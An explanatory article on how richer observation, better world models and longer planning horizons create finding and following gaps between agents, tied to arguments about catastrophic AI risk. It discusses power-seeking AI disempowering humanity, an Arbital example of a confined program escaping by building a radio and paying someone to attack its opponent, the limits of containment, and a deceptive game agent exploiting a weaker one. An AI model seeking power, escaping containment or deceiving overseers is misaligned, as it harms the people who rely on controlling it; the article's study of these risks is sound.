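# Capability gaps between AI agents and humans from richer world models and longer planning horizons

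## What the claim says and the terms it needs

In computer science and economics, an agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions to reach goals. A deer is an agent, and so are a mining company and a program that books flights. Agents in the same surroundings can find very different things to use. A deer has no use for a coal seam under a hillside. A person who knows that the black rock burns can dig it out and heat a house with it. A person who also plans decades ahead may see a reason to build a railway, because the mine will supply enough freight over the years to pay for the track. The seam's value to an agent depends on what the agent can observe and predict, and on how long it can wait.

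More generally, an agent that takes in more of its environment, predicts it better and plans further ahead may use resources and opportunities that other agents do not notice or cannot follow. Humans have this advantage over other animals, and one argument for catastrophic risk from AI is that AI agents could gain it over humans.

The part about resources is old. In 1933 the economist Erich Zimmermann defined them as "the environment in the service of man", which the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology lists among the best-known definitions. He argued that human wants and technical knowledge together turn the "neutral stuff" of the earth into resources. Econlib's *Resourceship* quotes his short version, that resources "are not, they become". Petroleum is a common example. Bradley (2007), in a journal article also titled *Resourceship*, cites the economist Murray Rothbard's remark that oil was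 a useless black liquid until people had cars and modern machinery. Zimmermann still held that nature sets the outer limits. Bodies and tools matter too, since a deer that understood combustion would still have no hands to dig with.

### The terms

*Observation* is the information an agent receives about its surroundings through senses, instruments or data. A geologist with a borehole log has an observation of an underground seam that the farmer working the land above it lacks. The standard mathematics separates observation from the true state of the world. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) lays out a framework in which the world is in some state at each moment, and the agent receives only a signal whose probability depends on that state. The agent must choose its next action based on the history of its signals and past actions.

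A *world model* is whatever in an agent lets it predict the results of an action in a given situation. A miner who expects the roof to fall if nobody props it has one, however crude. Researchers use the term loosely. Zhu notes that they apply it to video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict observations and actions together. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines it more narrowly, as any approximation of the true probabilities that the world moves from state *s* to state *s′* when the agent does *a*, provided the error stays within some bound ε. Under this definition, a better model is one with a smaller ε.

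Neither definition requires the world model to be a separate component. A chess program may search a tree of possible moves before it plays, or it may use a neural network that proposes a move immediately. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) counts what the network does as implicit planning. It is often hard to tell from the outside how much such a system is predicting.

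An agent's *planning horizon* is how far ahead, in steps or in time, it considers the consequences of its choices. The horizon is several months for a household that buys coal in September for the winter, and decades for a railway company. In the simplest formal version, the agent adds up its expected rewards over a fixed number of steps and ignores anything after that.

A *discount factor* gradually reduces the weight of future rewards instead of ignoring all rewards after a cutoff. It is a number γ between 0 and 1, and a reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γ*ᵗ*. Suppose the railway costs 100 today and returns 10 a year for ever, starting next year. Those returns are worth 10γ/(1 − γ) today. An investor with a γ of 0.9 values them at 90 and leaves the coal where it is, while one with a γ of 0.95 values them at 190 and builds, even though both have the same borehole log and make the same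 forecast. The break-even γ is about 0.91, equivalent to a discount rate of 10% a year. Economists of mining have long worried about this number. In 1913, L. C. Gray wrote that the "primary problem of conservation" was to find the proper rate of discount on the future (quoted in Bradley).

An agent can therefore have a short horizon because it cares little about distant payoffs or because it cannot foresee them. These two causes can be impossible to tell apart from behavior alone.

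### Comparing unlike agents

Most measures of intelligence suit only one type of subject, as *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* points out. Even an octopus and a dog are hard to compare, let alone a dog and a piece of software. In *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"*, the biologist Michael Levin (2019) proposes comparing minds by the extent in space and time of the goals they can pursue. He uses a diagram with distance on the horizontal axis and time on the vertical axis, with the past below and the future above. For each agent, he marks the most distant events that it can measure and tries to regulate. He calls the resulting shape a cognitive light cone, by analogy with the space-time diagrams of relativity.

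A tick's cone is tiny, because it senses and acts only on what is right next to it and has little memory or anticipation. A dog remembers a good deal, but nobody can get it to care about what will happen in two weeks or several miles away. Humans remember across roughly a century, anticipate decades ahead, and sometimes act on a planetary scale. Levin applies the same scheme to single cells. Healthy cells in a body exchange electrical signals and jointly maintain organs for up to a hundred years. A cancer cell has stopped communicating with its neighbors, and its multiplication may kill the host, and itself, within a year. Levin reads this as the cell's horizon shrinking in both time and space. He cites experiments in which researchers made normal tadpole pigment cells metastatic by altering the voltage of one group of cells, with no genetic change. That is decent evidence that communication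 between cells matters in cancer. It is weaker evidence that "goal" and "horizon" are the right words for what a cell has, although Levin means "goal" only in the engineer's sense of a feedback system that works to bring about a particular state.

The scale only partly fits the claim. It measures how far an agent's concerns extend, but not how accurately the agent predicts events within that range. It also leaves out anything the agent can foresee but does not try to influence. An astronomer who predicts the death of the sun but does nothing about it does not gain a larger cone. Levin concedes that the scheme needs much more work before anyone can apply it directly to animal behavior or AI.

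### From observation to options

The claim links these terms in a chain. Observing more lets an agent build a better model, because it cannot learn regularities in things it never detects. A better model makes longer planning worthwhile, because working out the twentieth step of a plan is of little use if the forecasts have usually gone wrong by the third. Longer planning then reveals options that shorter planners miss, especially those that bring only losses for a while before any gain. For example, someone who looks only two years ahead sees mostly the expense of building the railway.

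The claim's verbs have to be weak because one step does not guarantee the next. A large amount of data does not produce a good model in an agent that cannot learn from it, and an agent with an excellent model may not care what happens next year. Richens and colleagues proved a theorem about the link between models and planning. It assumes, among other things, that the agent observes the full state of its environment. Under these assumptions, an agent that can reach a wide range of goals with many successive stages must have learned a model, and the more stages it can handle, the more accurate the model must be. An agent that aims only at the immediate result of its next action need not have learned one. Successful long-range planning across many different goals therefore requires a good model, but the theorem does not establish whether agents with good models will plan far ahead.

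In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons used a faulty model to make a long-range forecast of what would happen to Britain as its cheap coal ran down. He estimated what different seams would cost to mine, assumed that demand would grow by 3.5% a year, and concluded that fuel costs would rise to a threatening level within a century, perhaps within a lifetime. According to Bradley, demand grew by 3% a year until 1880, then by 2%, and by less than 1% after 1900. Prices hardly moved after adjusting for inflation. Jevons had scarcely imagined that other domestic fuels would replace coal. Bradley uses the case to argue that enterprise keeps creating new mineral resources, and he blames government for the later decline of British coal output, which others might explain differently. Jevons's forecast was wrong whether or not Bradley is right about either point. The error could have been expensive,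 because Jevons recommended an export tax on coal to ward off the future he foresaw.

### Failing to find and failing to follow

When one agent exploits an opportunity that another missed, it matters a great deal whether the second agent can understand the opportunity when shown it. There is a *finding gap* between them if it can, and a *following gap* if it cannot, or cannot in time to respond.

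Chess gives a clear example of the finding gap. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, points out that anyone who could predict every move of the chess computer Deep Blue could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. A weaker player therefore cannot predict them all. But the rules are common knowledge, and a strong player who reviews the game afterwards can often see why the winning moves worked.

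The same entry and a companion piece, *strong uncontainability*, illustrate the next gap with the air conditioner. Someone from the 10th century who was asked how people a thousand years later might cool their houses could give clever answers, such as building somewhere colder or diverting a stream through the living room, but would not suggest air conditioning. More importantly, the same person could have the exact blueprint and still not expect the machine to cool anything, because it depends on electric motors and a relation between pressure and temperature, neither of which anyone knew about at the time.

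To tell the two gaps apart, one can show the second agent the complete strategy before anyone carries it out and ask it to predict the result. If it predicts correctly and could copy or block the strategy, the gap was one of finding. If it still sees no reason to expect success, the gap is one of following. The 10th-century observer fails this test but might pass after some physics lessons, so the depth of a following gap could be measured by how much teaching it takes to close. The definition includes time because a gap that takes a year of study to close is effectively permanent for someone who has to respond within a week. In the extreme case, no amount of teaching would help a chimpanzee understand an air conditioner. *Strong uncontainability* leaves open whether a superintelligent machine's strategies could be equally beyond humans.

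A surprising strategy doesn't show either gap unless it also works better than what the other agent would have done. A program may behave unpredictably because it searches parts of a problem that people find hard to think about, yet still be worse at the task overall. Arbital suggests that most anecdotes about AI systems doing surprising things fit this description.

In some domains no gap can open, however capable one side is. A perfect player of tic-tac-toe can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. Chemistry is far larger, but people know its rules well enough to be confident that no agent will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. Human psychology is the standard example of a domain where a gap could open, because it is complicated and only partly mapped, and the ways of exploiting it that people have found so far often came as a surprise. History also gives some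 reason to expect more surprises, though it doesn't show which domains hold them. People in the 10th century could not have anticipated the 20th, though the same species lived in both, and it would be quite a coincidence if the present generation were the first to know all the laws that matter.

### The place of the claim in the argument about risk

The claim is about ability. To do catastrophic harm, a capable agent must also have goals that conflict with human ones and the means to act on them.

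The most careful statement of the wider argument is probably the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which breaks it into six premises about the period up to 2070: (1) it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems of a certain kind; (2) there will be strong incentives to build them; (3) it will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do and still look attractive to deploy; (4) some deployed systems will seek power with very damaging effects; (5) this will grow until it disempowers more or less all of humanity; and (6) that will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the chance of all six being true at about 5%, and in May 2022 raised it to more than 10%.

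The systems in question outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, engineering, strategy and persuasion. They make and carry out plans using models of the world that represent fairly accurately what would follow from gaining power over people. The claim about models and horizons is a reason to take such systems seriously and to think that their attempts at power could succeed. It is not conclusive, and Carlsmith calls the popular analogy with humans and chimpanzees "suggestive, but far from airtight". The claim has no bearing on the premises about unintended goals. In Carlsmith's example, an AI system that loses money because it misjudged a stock has failed in competence. If it was instead pursuing a goal its designers did not intend, the problem is its objectives, and a better world model would only make it pursue them more effectively. Carlsmith also allows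 that a system could plan skilfully for a bad objective, such as sending electricity to one town and depriving another of it, and never consider a plan that involves seizing power.

A finding gap would be enough for this argument, because the premises require AI systems to outperform people but don't require people to be unable to understand what the systems did. A following gap would make things worse, mainly because it is hard for people to stop a plan they cannot recognize.

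Bengio and colleagues instead name three pillars of agency: intelligence, which covers knowledge and the reasoning that uses it; goal-directedness; and affordances, the range of actions open to the agent. A system needs all three to be dangerous in the way they fear, so removing any one should prevent most kinds of loss of control. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, would have a rich world model and no goals. They also mention restricting an agent to short planning horizons, because any plan to take control from humanity would probably be complex and slow. When they wrote, AI systems still did worse than good programmers on tasks longer than a few hours, but that limit has since risen considerably.

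It is open to dispute how separable the pillars are. Carlsmith thinks that planning toward objectives could arise as a by-product when developers train a system for something else, such as predicting text. An agent's affordances also depend partly on what it knows. Bengio and colleagues illustrate a lack of affordances with a person who has locked-in syndrome and so cannot act on the world, however intelligent they are. But many such patients can move their eyes, and some have dictated books that way. In an Arbital example, a program confined to playing tic-tac-toe switches its transistors to make a radio, reaches the internet, and pays a bystander to punch its opponent. The example is fanciful, but people who restrict an agent's actions do have to rely on their own model of what those actions can bring about. *Strong uncontainability* leaves open whether anyone could reasonably be 80% confident,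 or only 20%, of having contained even an AI system inside a sealed computer with no rich channel to the outside.

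## What more observation, a better model and longer planning each add

Suppose food lies in one of ten places, all equally likely, and an animal has time to search only one before dark. It finds the food with probability 0.1. A sensor that reveals the right place raises that to 1. If the animal had time to search all ten, it would find the food either way, and the sensor would only reduce the average number of visits from 5.5 to 1. So the value of better observation depends on what else the agent can do, and the same is true of better models and longer plans. These effects are easiest to separate when the agent has no opponent.

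### Observation

A sensor helps by changing what the agent does. A sensor that detected the food's color would not help here, because the animal would search the same place whatever the color. One that narrowed the search to five places would double the chance of success to 0.2. If the animal could reach only three of the ten places, its chance of success would be only 0.3 even with the perfect sensor.

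None of these sensors does any harm, though. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that free information never lowers the expected value of a lone decision maker's best choice. The agent can always ignore a signal and do what it would have done anyway, so responding to the signal as well as possible cannot be worse on average. In symbols, for an action a, a signal x and a payoff U,

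E[maxₐ E(U | a, x)] ≥ maxₐ E(U | a).

On the left the agent picks its action after seeing the signal, and on the right it picks one action for all signals. The two sides are equal only when the same action is best for every signal.

In the early 1950s the mathematician David Blackwell showed that one sensor is at least as good as another for every purpose exactly when adding noise to the first sensor's signal could reproduce the second's. For many pairs of sensors, this isn't possible in either direction. For example, if places 1 to 5 of the ten are on the near bank of a river and 6 to 10 are on the far bank, one sensor might reveal which bank the food is on, and another whether its place has an odd or even number. For an animal that cannot swim, the bank sensor leaves the chance of finding food at 0.1, while the odd-or-even sensor raises it to 0.2. An animal that only has to choose which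 bank to camp on is certain to choose correctly with the bank sensor, but has a 0.6 chance with the other. So one agent clearly observes more than another only when its information includes everything in the other's.

Good's result also requires that gathering the information takes no time, energy or other resources, and that nobody else, such as an opponent, responds to what the agent has learned. The expected value is the agent's own estimate, which can be wrong. An animal that trusts a faulty sensor expects to do better but does worse, so the practical value of observation depends on having a decent model of what the signals mean.

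### How errors add up along a plan

A plan is a chain of predictions. If each predicted step is right with probability 0.99, errors are independent, and one wrong step ruins the plan, then a plan of *n* steps works with probability 0.99*ⁿ*, which falls to 50% after about 69 steps. With a probability of 0.999 per step, it takes about 693 steps. For a small error rate ε, the chance of success falls to 50% after roughly 0.69/ε steps, so an agent that makes a tenth as many errors can plan about ten times as far.

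This is a good reason to expect a slight advantage in prediction to become a large one in planning. Telling these two agents apart over a single step would take many trials. Over 100 steps, one succeeds 37% of the time and the other 90%. Over 500 steps, the figures are under 1% and 61%.

But real errors may share a cause, such as a wrong map, and then a plan tends to go wrong in many places or in none. In chaotic systems such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially and better data help much less. Most importantly, an agent can look again after each step and revise the plan, so it needs to be right only about the next few steps. Frequent observation can therefore substitute for a good long-range model. It helps less with commitments that are hard to undo, such as the railway to the coal seam, where the money is spent before anyone sees how much freight the line carries.

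### When a shorter plan is better

If an agent's model is poor enough, planning further ahead can make the agent do worse even by the standard of its own long-term goals. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) explained why in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* by separating two discount factors that people usually treat as one. The true discount factor is fixed and determines how the agent's performance is measured, while the planning discount factor is an adjustable setting inside the agent. When the agent estimates its model from a limited number of observations and then plans as if the model were exact, a smaller planning discount factor, meaning a shorter horizon, can earn more reward as measured by the true discount factor.

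The reason is overfitting, which also makes an overly flexible curve follow the noise in data. A planner compares policies (complete rules for what to do in each state) and picks the one that looks best in its model. The more candidate policies there are, the more likely it is that one of them looks good by chance. The horizon determines the number of candidates. An agent that cares only about the next reward has one candidate, barring ties, which is to take the largest immediate reward in every state, and it needs no model of what comes next. As the discount factor approaches 1, a large share of all policies could be the best under some possible model. With ten states and two actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 policies.

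Jiang and colleagues turned this into a bound on the planning loss, the reward that the agent gives up compared with a perfect planner. A discount factor of γ corresponds to an effective horizon of *H* = 1/(1 − γ) steps. If *H*₀ is the true horizon and *H* the planning horizon, their bound becomes

loss ≤ R(H₀ − H) + 2RH² √[ln(2SAN/q) / 2n].

Here *R* is the largest reward available in one step, *S* and *A* are the numbers of states and actions, *N* is the number of candidate policies at that horizon, and *n* is how many times the agent has tried each action in each state. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − *q* if rewards are non-negative and the agent knows them. The first term is the loss from ignoring the distant future, and it shrinks as the planning horizon grows. The second is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model, and it grows with the square of the horizon and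 shrinks with the square root of the amount of data. The best horizon is therefore an intermediate one, and doubling it takes about four times as much data, ignoring the slow change in the logarithm.

The bound is very loose. For 25 tries per action and a true horizon of 100 steps, it never drops below 99, and the largest possible loss is 100. It is useful mainly for its shape, which the experiments support. The researchers generated 1,000 random worlds with ten states and two actions, and set the true discount factor at 0.99. In each world, agents built models from 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs of ten random actions, with 1,000 separate data sets for each amount. They then planned with discount factors from 0 to 0.99. The best discount factor rose with the amount of data, both on average and in almost every world. But its average stayed below 0.65, which means planning less than three steps ahead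 when the true horizon was 100.

The horizon was probably this short because of the worlds as well as the shortage of data. Each action could lead to any of five states out of ten, so the effects of a choice soon faded and the agent lost little by ignoring them. A three-step planner would lose much more in a world where a payoff lies at the end of a long, fixed sequence of actions.

Limited computation has the same effect as limited data. In a second test, the agent had an accurate model of a larger problem, in which a rover looks for valuable rocks, but could simulate only a limited number of futures before each move. With 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulations, an intermediate planning depth always gave the highest reward, and the best depth increased with the number of simulations. When the model is exact and the agent can search it completely, looking further ahead does no harm. Jiang,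 Singh and Tewari (2016) found in *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* that, with an accurate model, the loss from planning only a few steps ahead depends on how a problem's rewards and transitions are arranged.

An agent can avoid this trap by holding back part of its data to test different horizons. In the 2015 experiments, an agent that did this performed nearly as well as one using the best fixed horizon at every amount of data. Knowledge from other tasks can also help. *POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) considered an agent that meets a series of similar tasks and has little data on each. Giving it a good starting model, based on what the tasks had in common, reduced its losses and lengthened its best horizon even when it had only five samples per action. So an agent with wide experience may be able to plan further in an unfamiliar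 place than one that starts from nothing, if the new place resembles the old ones.

### The three effects in one system

Those worlds were tiny, and modern systems learn their models with neural networks. In *HaM-World* (2026), researchers at Xi'an Jiaotong University and three other universities tested such a system on simulated bodies. Before each movement, the planner generates several hundred sequences of six movements and scores them with its learned model. It makes the first movement of its chosen plan, observes the result and plans again. The researchers changed only the length of these sequences in already trained systems.

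| Task | Score at 6 steps | Score at 20 steps | Change | Best horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pole on a cart | 58.9 | 61.7 | +4.8% | 12 steps |
| Make a two-legged "cheetah" run | 184.4 | 168.1 | −8.8% | 14 steps |
| Reach a target with an arm | 150.6 | 126.0 | −16.3% | 6 steps |
| Spin an object with a finger | 254.0 | 36.0 | −85.8% | 6 steps |

Planning 20 steps ahead beat planning six ahead on only one task, and took three to five times as long to compute. On the finger task, the model's prediction error was 16 times as large at step 20 as at step 3. Model error may not explain the whole drop in performance, because the planner also had to cover much longer sequences with the same number of guesses, and it had trained on sequences of only eight steps. Either way, an agent like this gains little from a longer horizon until its other parts improve.

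In the same work, the researchers ran a fairly clean test of what a better model adds. They had their system and a rival, TD-MPC2, score the same 64 possible plans in the same 600 situations. TD-MPC2's errors in predicting reward were about three times as large. The researchers' system picked the plan that was actually best 33% of the time, compared with 15% for TD-MPC2, and its choices earned 27% more reward. A planner can pick the best plan without exact scores, as long as it ranks the plans correctly.

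Observation also had large effects. When the team hid a random 30% of the sensor readings at each step, the score on the finger task fell from 254 to 92. This drop somewhat overstates the value of the missing data, because the system received zeros in their place and was not retrained. A version without any memory of past observations scored 34 on the same task and 59 instead of 184 on the cheetah task, so a single sensor reading was evidently not enough to predict what would happen next.

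### What success at long tasks implies

A poor model therefore limits how far ahead an agent can usefully plan. Richens and colleagues proved a theorem about what success at long tasks implies about the quality of an agent's model. It bears on an old dispute over whether intelligent behavior requires a model. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that agents can behave intelligently by simply acting and reacting. Much of modern AI uses model-free learning, in which an agent learns from past reward which actions to take, without explicitly predicting their consequences. If model-free learning were enough for long and varied tasks, an agent could do them without a good model.

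The theorem applies to a world with a finite number of states, where taking action *a* in state *s* moves the world to state *s′* with a fixed probability *P*. The simplest goals are to reach some state at the next step or eventually. Goals can be combined into sequences or alternatives. A maintenance robot, for instance, might have to either repair a machine through a series of operations or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth *n* of a goal is the number of stages in its longest sequence. The failure rate δ is relative to the best possible agent. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 achieves every goal up to depth *n* at least 90% as often as the best possible agent would, so if the best possible agent would succeed half the time, this one must succeed at least 45% of the time.

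For any such agent, Theorem 1 states that someone who observes only its choices can work out an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If a transition has a probability of 0.5, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must reveal that probability to within about 0.24 at depth 11, which is not much better than a guess, and to within 0.07 at depth 101. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as a perfect one must reveal it to within 0.22 at depth 101. For a transition with a probability of 0.01, the permitted error at depth 101 and a failure rate of 0.1 is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so an agent can meet the standard and still treat a one-in-a-hundred accident as impossible.

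In the proof, an observer offers the agent bets, for example to estimate how likely a lever is to open a gate. The agent can meet its goal in two ways: by pressing a red button first and then having the gate open at most *k* times in 50 pulls of the lever, or by pressing a blue button first and then having it open more than *k* times. The agent cannot control how often the gate opens, so a competent agent presses the button for the likelier outcome. It presses blue when *k* is small and switches to red as *k* rises. A perfect agent switches at the median number of openings, which is 25 if the lever works half the time and 15 if it works 30% of the time. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, but if it were off by much, it would be choosing clearly worse bets and its failure rate would be too high. Dividing the switching point by 50 gives the estimate. Fifty pulls, with the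 stages in between, make a goal of depth 101. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole model without looking inside the agent.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the recovery method in a random world with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps, then offered them bets of various depths. With bets of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. But these agents were designed with explicit models, so the experiment shows only that the recovery method works. The argument that model-free agents must have learned the same information comes from the theorem.

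Theorem 2 shows that if an agent cares only about the next step, an observer can't recover any of its model from its choices, even though the model may be excellent. To open a gate in one move, the agent only needs to know which lever is more likely to work. It makes the same choice whether the chances are 0.2 and 0.1 or 0.9 and 0.8. The proof uses the extreme case of a world in which every action has the same effects. Any choice is then as good as any other, so an observer can learn nothing about the probabilities from what the agent chooses.

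### The limits of the theorem

The theorem makes strong assumptions. The world is finite, the agent observes all of it, and its rules never change. Every state can be reached from every other, which rules out irreversible events such as death or permanent bankruptcy. "Eventually" has no deadline, and depth counts stages instead of time, so an agent could pass the test even if each stage took a thousand years. The theorem also concerns new goals in a familiar world. Richens and a coauthor had shown in 2024 that adapting to changes in the world itself requires a model of cause and effect, which is a stronger requirement.

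Later work has relaxed some of these assumptions and found a problem with another. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that observe only part of the world and to agents that choose partly at random. Agents that choose partly at random must still learn about their environment, though the result requires their failure rate to be below one half and the recovered model is less accurate. The paper also shows that an agent needs to master far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

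Imperfect agents may not have one failure rate that holds for every goal. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that if an imperfect agent bases its choices only on the current state and the goal, then for any failure rate below 1 there is some goal, perhaps a very deep one, on which it fails more often. For such agents, raising *n* in Theorem 1 cannot keep producing a more accurate model, because the theorem's premise eventually fails. This fits how AI agents behave in practice. A web-shopping agent may depend on a few critical steps, such as logging in, choosing the right version of a product and submitting the order, and it can succeed with quite wrong ideas about the rest of the site.

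Lu and colleagues therefore check an agent's model one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible success rate depends on that transition alone. In the earlier example, with a probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, their error bound is about 0.08 at depth 11 and 0.04 at depth 101. This is tighter than Theorem 1's bound, but greater depth can never bring it below 0.03. Their procedure for certifying a transition also takes the true probability as an input, so people can use it only to confirm that an agent understands transitions whose probabilities they already know.

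These results limit how far an agent's model can be from the truth, and they would apply equally to a person who reliably completes long projects, so they don't show that an AI agent's model is better than a human's. They also can't be used to rank two agents, because each bound is only an upper limit on the error. A person who never attempts a goal of more than 11 stages might have a flawless model, while an agent that completes goals of 101 stages has one that is off by 0.07.

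The theorem might help close a gap, if one exists. Richens and colleagues suggest that people could extract models from capable agents and use them to check plans for safety, and the theorem's guarantee improves as the agents get better at long tasks. This might turn a finding gap into shared knowledge, but a following gap would be harder to close. The observer has to state each bet in terms of states they can already name and recognize, so the method would miss anything the agent tracks that people have no concept for. It also produces only a table of probabilities, which has 2,000 entries even for the 20-state world in the experiment.

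## What happens when one agent looks further ahead than another

Suppose a player can take either 3 coins or 1 coin. If the player takes 3, the opponent can then take 10 coins from the player. If the player takes 1, the game ends. A player who looks only one move ahead takes the 3 coins and ends up losing 7. A player who looks two moves ahead sees that loss coming and takes the single coin instead. The opponent would profit even if it had to supply the 3 coins as bait, because it would get 10 back.

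A one-sentence warning would be enough for the first player to avoid the trap, so this is a finding gap. A player who discounts the future steeply would take the 3 even if warned. With a discount factor of γ, taking the 3 is worth 3 − 10γ, which is more than 1 whenever γ is below 0.2.

### Exploiting a player with limited lookahead

In larger games, the player with more foresight has to work out which trap to set. Kroer and Sandholm (2020), in *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games*, studied this problem for games such as poker, where players hide information from each other. One player is fully rational and reasons about the whole game. The other looks *k* moves ahead and has an evaluation function *h* that scores how good each position looks. At each turn, the limited player considers the positions *k* moves ahead, assumes she will play as well as possible until then, and picks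 the action with the highest expected *h*. She may abandon her plan a move later, when she can see one move further. In the coin game, *k* is 1 and *h* is the number of coins in hand.

The rational player commits to a strategy in advance and the limited player responds to it. The time needed to compute the best commitment grows only polynomially with the size of the game if the limited player looks only one move ahead, always knows where she is in the game, and breaks ties by a fixed rule or to the rational player's disadvantage. Under these conditions, the rational player's plans don't affect which actions look best to the limited player, so the rational player can list those actions beforehand and plan around them. If the limited player looks two moves ahead, or can't always tell where she is in the game because, for example, some cards are hidden, the problem becomes NP-hard, and every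 known method can take exponentially long on some games. The problem is also hard if she looks one move ahead and breaks ties in the rational player's favor, and then no polynomial-time method can guarantee more than seven-eighths of the best possible result unless P = NP.

If the victim looks slightly further ahead, finding the best way to exploit it takes much more computation, though an imperfect strategy may still gain a lot. Kroer and Sandholm's program took about ten seconds at most to find the best strategy for a simplified poker game with 199 positions, but could not finish one with 1,935 positions in two hours.

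In their experiments, the limited player had a very good evaluation function, *h*, which gave the expected value of each position in an equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone). In Kuhn poker, a game with three cards and 55 positions, a rational player who moved first could still win extra money from her when she looked one move ahead, but she did as well as a perfect player when she looked two moves ahead. As the researchers added random errors to *h*, the rational player's winnings rose steadily at both depths. In the 199-position game, looking one move ahead was much worse than looking two ahead when the errors were small, but about equally bad when they were large, so longer planning again helped little without decent predictions.

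Kroer and Sandholm prove that even exact equilibrium values don't always protect the limited player. Those values are calculated as if the opponent will play the equilibrium from then on, which an exploiter need not do.

The model's main weakness is its assumption that the rational player knows *h*. An exploiter who is wrong about how the opponent evaluates positions can also fall into a trap, and a cunning opponent might encourage the mistake. Kroer and Sandholm think the assumption is reasonable for opponents that don't strategize about the exploiter's beliefs, such as fare dodgers or a population of cells adapting to a medical treatment. It is harder to defend for people who know someone is trying to exploit them.

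The limited player, by contrast, knows the rational player's entire strategy. She uses it correctly within her lookahead, but beyond that she can rely only on *h*. She can therefore lose to a plan she knows in full, which makes this a simple formal example of a following gap.

### Acting on a rival's reactions

An agent with more foresight can also gain without setting a trap. Mirrokni, Thain and Vetta (2018), in *On the Implications of Lookahead Search in Game Playing*, analyzed games in which each player looks a fixed number of moves ahead and assumes, to save computation, that the others look less far. In one case, two firms each choose how much to produce. Suppose the price is 1 minus total output and production costs nothing. If each firm simply responds to the other's current output, both settle at one-third and earn 0.111 each. A firm that foresees its rival's reaction can produce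 one-half instead, because the rival will then cut back to one-quarter. The firm with foresight earns 0.125, and the rival earns 0.0625. The rival makes no mistake, since one-quarter is its best reply. Learning of the plan would help the rival only if it could also commit to an output.

The advantage of looking further ahead disappears when both firms do it. Mirrokni and colleagues found that if both look two moves ahead, total output is 12.5% higher than with short-sighted firms, and the combined benefit to buyers and firms is 5.5% higher. In the example, each firm then earns only about 0.094, which is less than if neither had looked ahead, so buyers get all of the benefit. In some resource-sharing games, short-sighted players are sure to reach a tolerable outcome for the group, while players who look two moves ahead can reach an arbitrarily bad one. I. J. Good's result that free information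 never hurts applies only to a lone decision maker.

### What the weaker side can predict

A weaker chess player can't foresee every move of a stronger one such as Deep Blue, but can still predict who will win. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates this with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, the weaker player gives every legal move a probability, and RandomBlue chooses its move at random according to those probabilities. The player is then exactly as unsure of RandomBlue's next move as of Deep Blue's, yet expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. An unlikely move by Deep Blue is bad news for the player, because the program has probably found something the player missed, whereas the same move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

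To predict the outcome, the observer needs to know the other agent's goal and have some reason to trust its skill, but doesn't need to understand its methods. A medieval householder who couldn't understand an air conditioner's blueprint might still expect the device to cool the house if the builder had promised it would and had a good record.

Predicting the outcome is also of limited use, because a player who is sure that Deep Blue will win still doesn't know which move to guard against.

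### Detecting a deeper opponent

A weaker player may be able to defend itself against an opponent it doesn't understand by noticing that events don't match its expectations. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) tested this on simulated agents that differ in how many layers of modeling they use. A level −1 agent reacts to events without modeling anyone. A level 0 agent assumes that its opponent is at level −1, and a level 1 agent assumes that its opponent is at level 0. Because each agent can consider only opponents simpler than itself, no amount of evidence will lead a level 0 agent to correctly model a level 1 opponent.

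The agents played 12 rounds of the ultimatum game. In each round, a sender offers the receiver a share of one unit of money, and if the receiver refuses, both get nothing. The level 0 receiver expected either a selfish sender, who would raise a low offer after a refusal, or one who made offers at random. Refusing a random sender doesn't improve its later offers, so the receiver would accept almost anything from one. The level 1 sender exploited this by opening with a high offer, which a simple selfish sender would be very unlikely to make, then cutting its offers sharply once the receiver had concluded that it was random. A random sender is equally likely to make any offer, so the low ones gave the receiver no reason to change its mind. The sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected.

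The researchers then gave the receiver an alarm with two checks. One compared the pattern of offers with what each familiar type of sender would produce, and the other compared the receiver's total winnings with what it should have earned from that type. If no familiar type passed both checks, the receiver refused every later offer, which lowered both sides' winnings. The receiver never worked out what the sender was doing, but the sender could simulate the alarm and foresee the refusals, so it made better and more varied offers until doing so no longer benefited it. In one such test, the alarm cut the ratio of the sender's total winnings to the receiver's by more than 40%.

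The alarm has to be neither too strict nor too lax. At strict settings, even senders who really were random set it off, and the receiver lost money by refusing them. Some settings also cut the receiver's winnings against a deceptive sender by more than half. No setting was best against every type of sender.

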